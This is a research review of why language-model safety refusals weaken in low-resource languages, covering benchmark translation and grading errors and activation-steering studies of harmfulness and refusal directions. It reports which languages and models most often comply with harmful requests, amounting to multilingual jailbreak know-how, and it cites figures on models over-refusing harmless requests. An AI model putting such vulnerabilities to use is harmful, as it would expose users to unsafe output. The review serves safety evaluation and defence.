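On average, models are less safe in low-resource languages. Researchers often say they are "systematically" less safe, but the average poorly predicts how any particular model will behave. In Aziz and colleagues' language tiers, refusals fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

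The amount of text in a language predicts the gap better than most alternatives. In Ivanova's test, the model complied with harmful requests more often at each step down in resource class. Compliance did not track the number of speakers. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, but the model complied far more often in Yoruba. The test covered only one model and five languages, though, and there are exceptions elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer unsafe requests in Turkish than in Bengali, although Turkish has much more web text. In Gaikwad's test, the same model gave as many unsafe answers in Hindi as in Yoruba.

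Language family also seems to matter in the largest test. Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the African Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds are the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones, so the share of unsafe answers rises by less than 60% to 90%. If 20% of answers in an Indo-European language were unsafe, 29% to 32% would be unsafe in a language from the African families.

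Differences between language families may reflect other factors, such as how much text each language has. Many Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages have very little text, and translation software handles them badly. Migone found this problem in the riskiest families. Ivanova's results also vary widely within a single family, Indo-European, where the model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which has a great deal of web text, and the model may have drawn on that text.

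Those two languages are also both written in Cyrillic, as is Bashkir, so script alone can't explain the gap, though it could still matter in combination with other factors. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Iranian Persian, which uses the Arabic script. A model that had learned Persian mostly in that script might fail to apply what it knew to Tajik. Testing the same Tajik requests in both scripts could check this. Word order had no meaningful effect in Welo Data's analysis.

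The choice of model often makes more difference than the language. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, English scores ranged from 0.20 for Mistral Large to 1.00, while no model's score changed by more than 0.12 when the other languages were added. Users would have been better protected with Claude Opus 4.8 in any of the four languages than with Mistral Large in English.

Models from the same developer can also differ. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped by 0.03 on the multilingual set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's dropped by 0.12. Larger models did better on that set than smaller ones from the same developer, but in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus complied with more translated requests than the 8-billion-parameter version. The next 8-billion-parameter version, Apertus 1.5, cut harmful compliance on translated HarmBench requests from 10.1% to 1.9%. It also refused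 25.1% of the matching harmless requests, up from 10.2%, so part of the improvement may have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

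## How much of the measured gap comes from translated test prompts?

Most multilingual safety tests consist of translated English requests, and a bad translation can change whether a request is harmful. In carefully translated tests, such mistakes seem to explain only a small part of the gap between languages. They could explain much more in tests where nobody corrected the machine translations, but no study has measured how much. Grading errors may matter at least as much as translation errors.

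A translation error in a test prompt can make a model look safer or more dangerous in a language than it is. Suppose a request about stealing a car is mistranslated as a question about warming one up. A model will probably answer it, and should. If the grader sees the translated question, the answer counts as safe, and the test has lost a harmful request that the model might have answered. If the grader sees the English original and counts anything but a refusal as compliance, the test records a failure that never happened.

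### How good are the translations?

Deng and colleagues introduced MultiJail, a test set of 315 English requests and their translations into nine languages, reportedly by native speakers. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate the 945 translations into those languages. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so 11% had some fault. One Bengali translation used the word for medicine instead of the word for illegal drugs.

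XSafety, another widely used set, looks better. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced it, describes translating the requests with Google Translate and then paying professional translators to proofread them in two rounds. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), more than 99% of a random 10% sample of the translations passed inspection. But that figure comes from XSafety's creators, whose standard may have been more lenient. The proofreading cost $3,000 for about 25,000 translated items, or 12 cents each, so the translators can't have spent long on any of them.

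In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked 500 items each in Bengali and Malay and found errors in 71% of a language model's first Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Checking and revising the translations cut these rates to 12% and 3%. Not all of these errors would change whether a request is harmful, since the team also wanted the wording to suit the local culture. Still, several of the tests with large gaps used machine translations with little or no correction, and Migone found that the riskiest language families also tended to have garbled translations.

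### Separating the prompt from the language

A model might give an unsafe answer in Swahili because it is generally unsafe, because it handles Swahili badly, because the request is difficult in any language, or because something went wrong with that request in Swahili. A harmful-compliance rate does not distinguish between these causes. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. They treated models as students, prompts as questions, and safe answers as correct answers.

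They put the MultiJail requests to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most models ran with several settings for how random their answers should be, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration received every request ten times in each of the ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded them. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

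where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general safety
- δ, how much safer or less safe that particular model is in the language
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes all prompts for all models
- τ, how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict
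- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

In a made-up example, a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has α = 2 and β = 0. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2 × 1), or 88%. In Swahili, δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3, so the chance falls to σ(2 × (0.8 − 0.3)) = σ(1), or 73%. If a mistranslation also gives this prompt a τ of 1, the chance falls to σ(2 × (0.8 − 1.3)) = σ(−1), or 27%. The model and the language (δ and γ) account for 15 points of the total drop, and the mistranslation (τ) accounts for the other 46.

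### What the 1% figure covers

Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic quality measures. Better translations tended to have a smaller τ, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ.

The 1% covers only translation problems that affect some prompts more than others, so it isn't the share of the gap between languages that translation explains. If every Swahili prompt were slightly stilted, and models therefore missed the harm a little more often, the effect would be even across prompts and end up in γ.

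The correlation would also be small if a few bad translations strongly affected the results while the rest had no effect, and there are signs of this. Translations that native speakers rated as poor had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Six of the 50 largest prompt-specific gaps in Chinese, Thai and Bengali involved severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. One request, which used an English slang term for starting a car without its key, produced seven of the 15 largest gaps across all nine languages.

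A few mistranslated prompts hardly change an average over 315 prompts. Four of the six severe mistranslations were in Bengali, and models answered these unsafely between 6% and 57% of the time. Even if the models had always handled the English versions safely, these four would have raised the overall rate of unsafe answers in Bengali by only 0.4 percentage points. No native speakers rated the Swahili and Javanese translations, so the effect could be larger in those languages, where prompt-specific gaps were most common.

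Some prompts had large gaps despite a perfect translation. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned an American agency or identity number that would mean little to a Bengali reader. In five of the 12, the request also came across differently, for instance as less threatening or less specific. These mismatches are a plausible cause of some gaps, but the speakers didn't examine prompts without large gaps for comparison, and a test written largely with the United States in mind may have such mismatches throughout.

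GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless even in English, including one about protecting a credit card from criminals. If a model answers that request in English but declines it in Thai, its harmful-compliance rate is lower in Thai, although its behaviour there is worse.

### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so counting models is more informative. With one standard setting each, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% of the time in Bengali.

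Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's answers for signs that it had not understood the requests in low-resource languages. GPT-4.1 mini found such signs in 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. With those answers excluded, the rate of unsafe answers was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali.

Simple incomprehension doesn't explain the reversal in Grok. Zhang and colleagues checked for answers that asked for a translation or had nothing to do with the request, but this check would have missed a refusal triggered by one alarming word in a request that the model only half understood. They didn't run the check on DeepSeek or Claude.

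When the test was repeated with XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, the same number as before. But eight fewer Grok configurations were among them, and eight from OpenAI's GPT family now were. Which models are safer outside English evidently depends partly on the test.

The English requests might also become less effective when translated. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because all the models received the same translations and only some model families showed the reversal. But translation could weaken the requests more for some models than for others, and there is evidence for this in Korean. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate English requests about national security and public safety into Korean, then tested 14 models. Testers had previously refined the English wording against mainly American models. On a scale from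 0 to 100, harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English.

Lee and colleagues then reduced each request to one or two plain sentences, and the average difference almost disappeared. The five closed models, available only through their developers' services, complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while the five general-purpose open models complied 6.0 points more often. The open models' apparent safety in Korean therefore seems to have come from the original wording losing its effect. The closed models remained somewhat safer in Korean, but models in general also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many as in English.

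This split is a reason not to extend Zhang and colleagues' result to all models, because they describe all the models they tested as closed. They include DeepSeek in that group, while Lee and colleagues class DeepSeek V3.2 as open. Korean also has far more web text than Swahili or Javanese, so the same split might not appear in low-resource languages.

### Do translated tests understate the risk?

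Even an accurate translation of an American request may poorly represent what people in Nigeria or Uganda would ask. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes that translated tests inherit the "harm structure" of their English source, meaning they cover the crimes, institutions and insults that the writers of the English prompts had in mind. Ning and colleagues cite research in which models produced much less toxic output in response to translated text than to text originally written in the same languages.

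Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, compared the two approaches in seven African languages. They took 100 harmful requests from a public English set and had translators correct machine translations of them. They also had native speakers adapt the English requests to African settings, for example by naming local exams in a request about cheating, before translation. The table shows harmful-compliance rates in percent, with the African languages averaged. (Grok 3 has no results for Xhosa.)

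| Model | English, original | African languages, translated | English, adapted | African languages, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 15 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Grok 3 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 32 | 17 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 18 | 21 | 23 |
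| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

In African languages, every model complied more often with the adapted requests than with the translated ones. Akinode and colleagues conclude that translation-only tests underestimate the risk, which is reasonable if risk means how often models give harmful answers. But compliance also rose in English, and for eight of the nine models it rose more than in the African languages. DeepSeek's gap between English and the African languages shrank from 19 points to 8, and Llama's from 11 to 2. Translated tests may therefore understate how often models give harmful answers in African languages while overstating the gap with English.

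The adapted requests also contain more names and detail than the originals, which may make them harder to handle regardless of language or setting. Other studies found no general increase in risk from local references. The models Neuwinger and colleagues tested mostly complied less often with localised requests than with plain translations. In Lee and colleagues' test, Korean settings lowered harm scores by about 4 points. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found that local references had no uniform effect on models' internal refusal signals.

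Better translation might raise compliance. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, report that average harmful compliance rose from 59.8% with machine-translated prompts to 75.8% with human-translated ones. But the English rate also rose by 15 points, so translation can't explain the whole increase.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from questions on sensitive subjects that 155 African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six countries had written for an earlier project. Abdullahi and colleagues took some of the English questions and had GPT-5 write rules for how a chatbot should respond to each. Two other language models then wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into African languages.

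The test also measures whether a model can identify conversations that break the rules, rather than whether it refuses requests. Identifying them is the job of a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers for harm. The table shows F1 scores for four of the 15 models. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

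| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Most models did much worse on the African-language versions, so a good English score doesn't guarantee a good score on translated African content. Translation errors may account for some of the drop. For gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model, translating the rules as well as the conversation lowered the score by another 30 points. The rules were hard to translate. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 100, their translations averaged 43 in Igbo and 54 in Yoruba, while those of the conversations averaged 92 in both. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded any item whose rules or conversation scored below 70, which left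 only 98 of 388 Igbo items. They dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because its translations scored close to zero.

Translation quality doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Conversations in Swahili and in Ewe, a language of Ghana, both scored 97 for translation quality. Yet with the rules left in English, models misjudged 41% of the Ewe conversations and 19% of the Swahili ones. The models probably know less Ewe than Swahili. The quality scores might also be wrong, because a language model produced them and no Ewe speaker checked them.

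### Errors in grading

Akinode and colleagues sorted answers into three groups: harmful, refused and off-target. An off-target answer neither refuses nor supplies what the user wanted, often because the model seems to have misunderstood. Averaged over the models and three of the study's five sets of requests, the results were:

| Answer | English | African languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 15.8% | 17.2% |
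| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Off-target | 6.1% | 20.1% |

For the same models and answers, the measured gap would be 15 percentage points if a grader counted everything except a refusal as compliance, but only 1.4 points if it counted only harmful content. The choice of what to count can therefore matter far more than the few severe mistranslations in MultiJail.

The labels are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 assigned them, and three native speakers per language independently labelled a sample of 50 answers from each of five models. Its labels matched the speakers' majority label on 80% of the answers in Swahili, 70% in Hausa, 66% in Chichewa, 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Newer models were only slightly better, with average agreement of 70% for Gemini 3.5 and 68% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1. Grading errors this frequent could easily produce a gap of 1.4 points.

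Zhang and colleagues report much better agreement, with two human evaluators matching GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of 300 answers. But the evaluators and GPT-5.2 chose between only two labels, safe and unsafe, and most answers in the study were safe, which makes high agreement easier.

For six of the ten languages, the human check relied on Google Translate. Translation can turn a garbled answer into fluent English or lose the detail that made it dangerous, so the evaluator ends up grading something the model didn't write. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. It averaged 0.91 in the six languages checked through Google Translate and 0.75 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where native speakers took part. With only 30 answers per language, this difference may be due to chance. It could also mean that translation hid the kinds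 of problems native speakers noticed, in which case the higher agreement would indicate a less reliable check.

Different graders can also give different rates for the same answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the share of GPT-4o mini's answers graded unsafe rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Graders disagree more in some languages than in others, so the choice of grader could also change the measured gap between languages. Agreement among three graders, measured with a version of kappa, was 0.78 in English and 0.66 in Javanese. Lee and colleagues found that the panel of three graders that did best on the original English requests had an F1 of 0.88 out of 1 on those requests, but only 0.75 on requests with both Korean wording and a Korean setting.

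### What natively written tests gain and lose

LinguaSafe has about 45,000 items in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Serbian, Malay and Bengali. Some are translated or adapted from existing material, while others come from forums, social media and material that native speakers helped to find. The items from these sources can include local slang and prejudices that an English test would probably leave out. XL-SafetyBench gives each country its own 25 harm categories, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws.

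Results from native test items are hard to compare across languages. Zhang and colleagues point out that LinguaSafe's native items have no matching versions in the other languages. On Ning and colleagues' vulnerability score, where higher is worse, GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 24.5 in Bengali and 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0, 24.0 and 28.3. Ning and colleagues class Hungarian as medium-resource and Bengali as low-resource, so one might expect both models to score worse in Bengali. Both models may be less safe in Hungarian, or the Hungarian items may be harder.

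How researchers collect native text can also make one language's test harder than another's. Ning and colleagues used two safety classifiers to pick out harmful material. If the classifiers work less well in Bengali than in Russian, they may have kept only the most blatant Bengali examples, which a model would recognise more easily.

Lee and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making four versions of each culture-specific request, combining English and Korean wording with American and Korean settings. This separates the effect of the language from that of the setting, but every request still started out in English. A fuller test would also include requests first written in Korean or Yoruba and then translated into English. If models complied more often in Yoruba whichever language a request was first written in, the language itself would be the likely cause. If they complied more often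 in each request's original language, the likely cause would be translation. Zhang and colleagues know of no existing test set that is natively written, matched across languages and free of ambiguous requests.

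## What happens inside a model that fails to refuse?

Even a well-translated and correctly graded test doesn't show whether a model that answers a harmful request failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. A model needs more training in Khmer if it can't distinguish harmful Khmer requests from harmless ones, but it may only need training on when to refuse if it can.

To distinguish the two failures, researchers look at the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. In open models, these numbers often separate harmful from harmless requests even when the model fails to refuse. But in the languages with the least text, they separate the two kinds of request less well than the first results suggested.

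### The harmfulness direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer gives every token a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token. The last token's activations can reflect the whole request, because the model has already processed everything before it.

To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run many harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the last token's activations at one layer. They average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of 1:

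v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A request with activations h then has the harmfulness score

s = h · v

which measures how far the request lies along that direction.

In a made-up example, a model has only two activations per token, so each request can be drawn as a point on a graph. The harmful requests centre on (6, 5) and the harmless ones on (2, 2). The arrow from the harmless centre to the harmful one goes 4 across and 3 up, so its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful centre scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8, and the harmless centre scores 2.8. A new request at (5, 4) scores 6.4, which is closer to the harmful centre's score, so it looks more like the harmful group.

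This method comes from work on refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one such direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

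*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, a newer reasoning model. However, its evidence that the harm direction affects judgements held up in Qwen2.5 14B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the effect disappeared under a stricter control. If the two directions are separate, a model can encode that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it.

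### Refusals and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in three open models. They used Google Translate to extend an existing set of translated requests to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows refusal rates in percent, averaged over the languages in each tier.

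| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium | Harmful, low | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, medium | Harmless, low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 9.8 |

In low-resource languages, the models refused harmful requests less often and harmless requests more often. In some cases, they refused both at nearly the same rate. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones.

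The true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower. When people checked 600 answers in low-resource languages, their labels differed from GPT-4o mini's on 45, and in 32 of those only GPT-4o mini had labelled the answer a refusal.

Aziz and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. The model rarely refused in some of the languages with a high AUC.

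But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average in all three models. This could stop a model from refusing even if the two groups remain easy to separate. Suppose a model refuses every request that scores above 6:

| Language (made-up scores) | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 7, 7.5, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 3.5, 4 | 4 of 4 |
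| Khmer | 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1, 2, 2.5, 3 | 1 of 4 |

In Khmer, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But the model answers three of the four harmful requests, although a cut-off of 4 would have caught all four.

If low scores cause the missing refusals, raising them should bring refusals back. Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding different amounts of the harmfulness direction to the activations. Refusals in low-resource languages rose, and they peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages, as the explanation predicts. But some harmful requests still got answers, so low scores can't be the whole explanation.

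### Restoring refusals with 32 examples

Aziz and colleagues turned this test into a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier uses the activations to predict whether a request is harmful. The method then pushes the activations towards refusal if the prediction is harmful, and away from refusal if it is harmless. They train the classifier on requests in high-resource languages, optionally adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

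The measure of success is selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | No repair | High-resource examples only | With 32 target-language examples per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
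| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, selectivity improved in all 18 combinations of model and language. CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods given the same data, averaged 33.6 and 6.8. CAST was no better than leaving the models unchanged, and AdaSteer was much worse because it refused more than half of the harmless requests.

The repair raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, still well short of the 87.9% in high-resource languages. Without target-language examples, it made Llama worse.

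The remaining failures also differ by model. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of them harmless, so a better classifier could fix most of them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, but the model still did not refuse after the push. In Amharic, an extreme case, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests, but Qwen refused only 32.2%.

Qwen may be unable to write a proper refusal in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers review answers from several models, and the reviewers found severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen 2.5's output. The judge counted garbled answers as failures to refuse, so some of the apparent failures to act on harm could be due to Qwen's poor Amharic.

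Aziz and colleagues also tried the repair on harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages of Indonesia. Native speakers had written or edited the requests, so clumsy translation is less likely to explain the results. The classifier missed only about 5% of the requests, and refusal rates rose from 6–16% to 60–89%. But the accuracy tests on these requests still used harmless examples from the original collection of general instructions, which may be easy to tell from harmful requests.

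### Harmless requests that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that Aziz and colleagues' high AUC scores depend on easy comparisons. A model can separate a request about weapons from a request for a cake recipe by topic alone. It's harder to recognise that a question about killing a frozen computer program is harmless.

Researchers trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using activations from English requests, then applied it to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless requests were general instructions. In the hard test, they came from XSTest and resembled harmful ones. The table shows AUC for some of the languages.

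| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The easy test reproduces the earlier finding, but in the hard test, separation in Amharic falls almost to chance. This weakens the claim that the models detect harmful requests in low-resource languages but fail to refuse them. A high AUC on easy comparisons may only mean that the activations reflect a request's topic or style.

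Translation quality could explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about equally well, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The check measures overlapping strings of characters, though, so a translation could score well and still lose the one word that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless lookalike.

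Tokenization is another possible cause. Qwen's tokenizer splits Telugu text into about eight tokens for every English word, compared with about one for Mandarin, which may spread the meaning across too many tokens for the last one to reflect it. After adjusting for this and for translation quality, Balani and Panda no longer found a statistically significant effect of resource tier. With only nine languages, they couldn't separate the two causes.

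The paper also describes XSTest's 200 "harmful" requests as safe ones written to look unsafe. This is probably a slip in the text, because XSTest contains exactly 200 unsafe requests. If the description were accurate, the hard test would compare two groups of harmless requests and provide little evidence about harm.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, also used closely matched harmless requests, but their results support Aziz and colleagues. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, using 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a similarity of about 0.90 to the English one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average harmful and harmless requests were about 60% to 67% as far apart in the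 Indian languages as in English, which resembles the weaker scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

The activation changes that accompanied refusal were nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and were largest in the late layers. To test whether the two were still connected, Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal at every step as the model wrote. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless requests. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

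Sarvam-30B divides most of its layers into 128 smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. In the middle of the model, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, only zero to two were. This suggests that the harm signal gets lost between the middle and last layers. The model may recognise harm in much the same way across languages but produce refusals through different experts in each.

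These results may be consistent with Balani and Panda's. Sarvam's developers built it for the five Indian languages in the test, and Hindi also held up well in Balani and Panda's hard test. A model may detect harm reliably in languages it handles well and much less reliably in Amharic.

### Do different languages share a refusal direction?

Aziz and colleagues built on *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), in which Wang, Wang and colleagues created the original set of translated requests and tested 14 languages. They calculated a refusal direction for each language, also from a difference of averages, and chose the layer and token position where it affected refusals most. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. Changing activations along the English direction changed refusals in every other language tested, although the effect was weaker in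 Yoruba. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction cut harmful compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The two teams use different names for closely related directions. Aziz and colleagues also chose each model's layer by how much the direction affected refusals, so their "harmfulness" direction may partly capture refusal itself. The teams disagree more about why refusals fail. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation between harmful and harmless requests in languages other than English. They measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when each group is compact and far from the other. The table lists some of these scores beside harmful-compliance rates.

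| Model | Separation, English | Separation, German | Separation, Yoruba | Compliance, English | Compliance, German | Compliance, Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% |

Harmful and harmless requests are separated best in English, but the degree of separation doesn't explain the difference between German and Yoruba. In Llama and Qwen, the two groups are further apart in Yoruba than in German, yet the models comply with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful requests the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones they refused. The models may have been unsure about the requests they answered, or the scores for those requests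 may have shifted below the level that triggers refusal, as Aziz and colleagues propose.

Ivanova repeated the work on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found that separation did track refusals in that model. Separation was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Adding the English refusal direction almost eliminated harmful compliance in Belarusian. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model still answered more than 40% of harmful requests, down from about 90%.

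Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik had little of the expected effect on refusals in any language, including their own. A direction may be hard to estimate in a language where the model hardly ever refuses. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but the two were more alike several layers later. The Tajik direction matched the English one best at an earlier layer. A test at only the best layer for English may therefore miss information that the model encodes at other layers. Balani and Panda chose their layers this way, so their near-chance result in Amharic doesn't prove that Qwen encodes no information about harm in that language.

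### Do the findings conflict?

Most of these findings are compatible because they come from different measurements. AUC depends only on which requests score higher, so it can stay high when all the scores fall. Silhouette scores also depend on how spread out each group is, and similarity between directions does not measure how well individual requests separate.

Oppong and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the rest. They scored requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili along the English direction and measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless requests remained. If the average scores are 5 points apart in English and 0.5 points apart in Hausa, 10% remains. The table shows what remained for translated requests that native speakers had corrected.

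| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

A negative number means that harmful requests scored lower, on average, than harmless ones. This is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' high AUC scores in Amharic and Swahili. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference in Llama, since Oppong and colleagues report results for layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 10. It is less likely to explain the difference in Qwen, where the layers were 16 and 15. Relying on English alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Balani and Panda also did this and still got an AUC of 0.977 for Amharic in their easy test. The most likely remaining cause is that the requests came from a different collection.

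Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode harmful ideas but fail to connect them to refusal. Part of their evidence is that literal translations and locally adapted versions of the harmful requests produced almost the same activation direction within each language. But they calculated both directions by subtracting the same harmless average, which would make them look similar even if the model had encoded no harm in either version. They also didn't test whether changing the activations would restore refusals, and they acknowledge that tokenization may have distorted the results, especially in Amharic.

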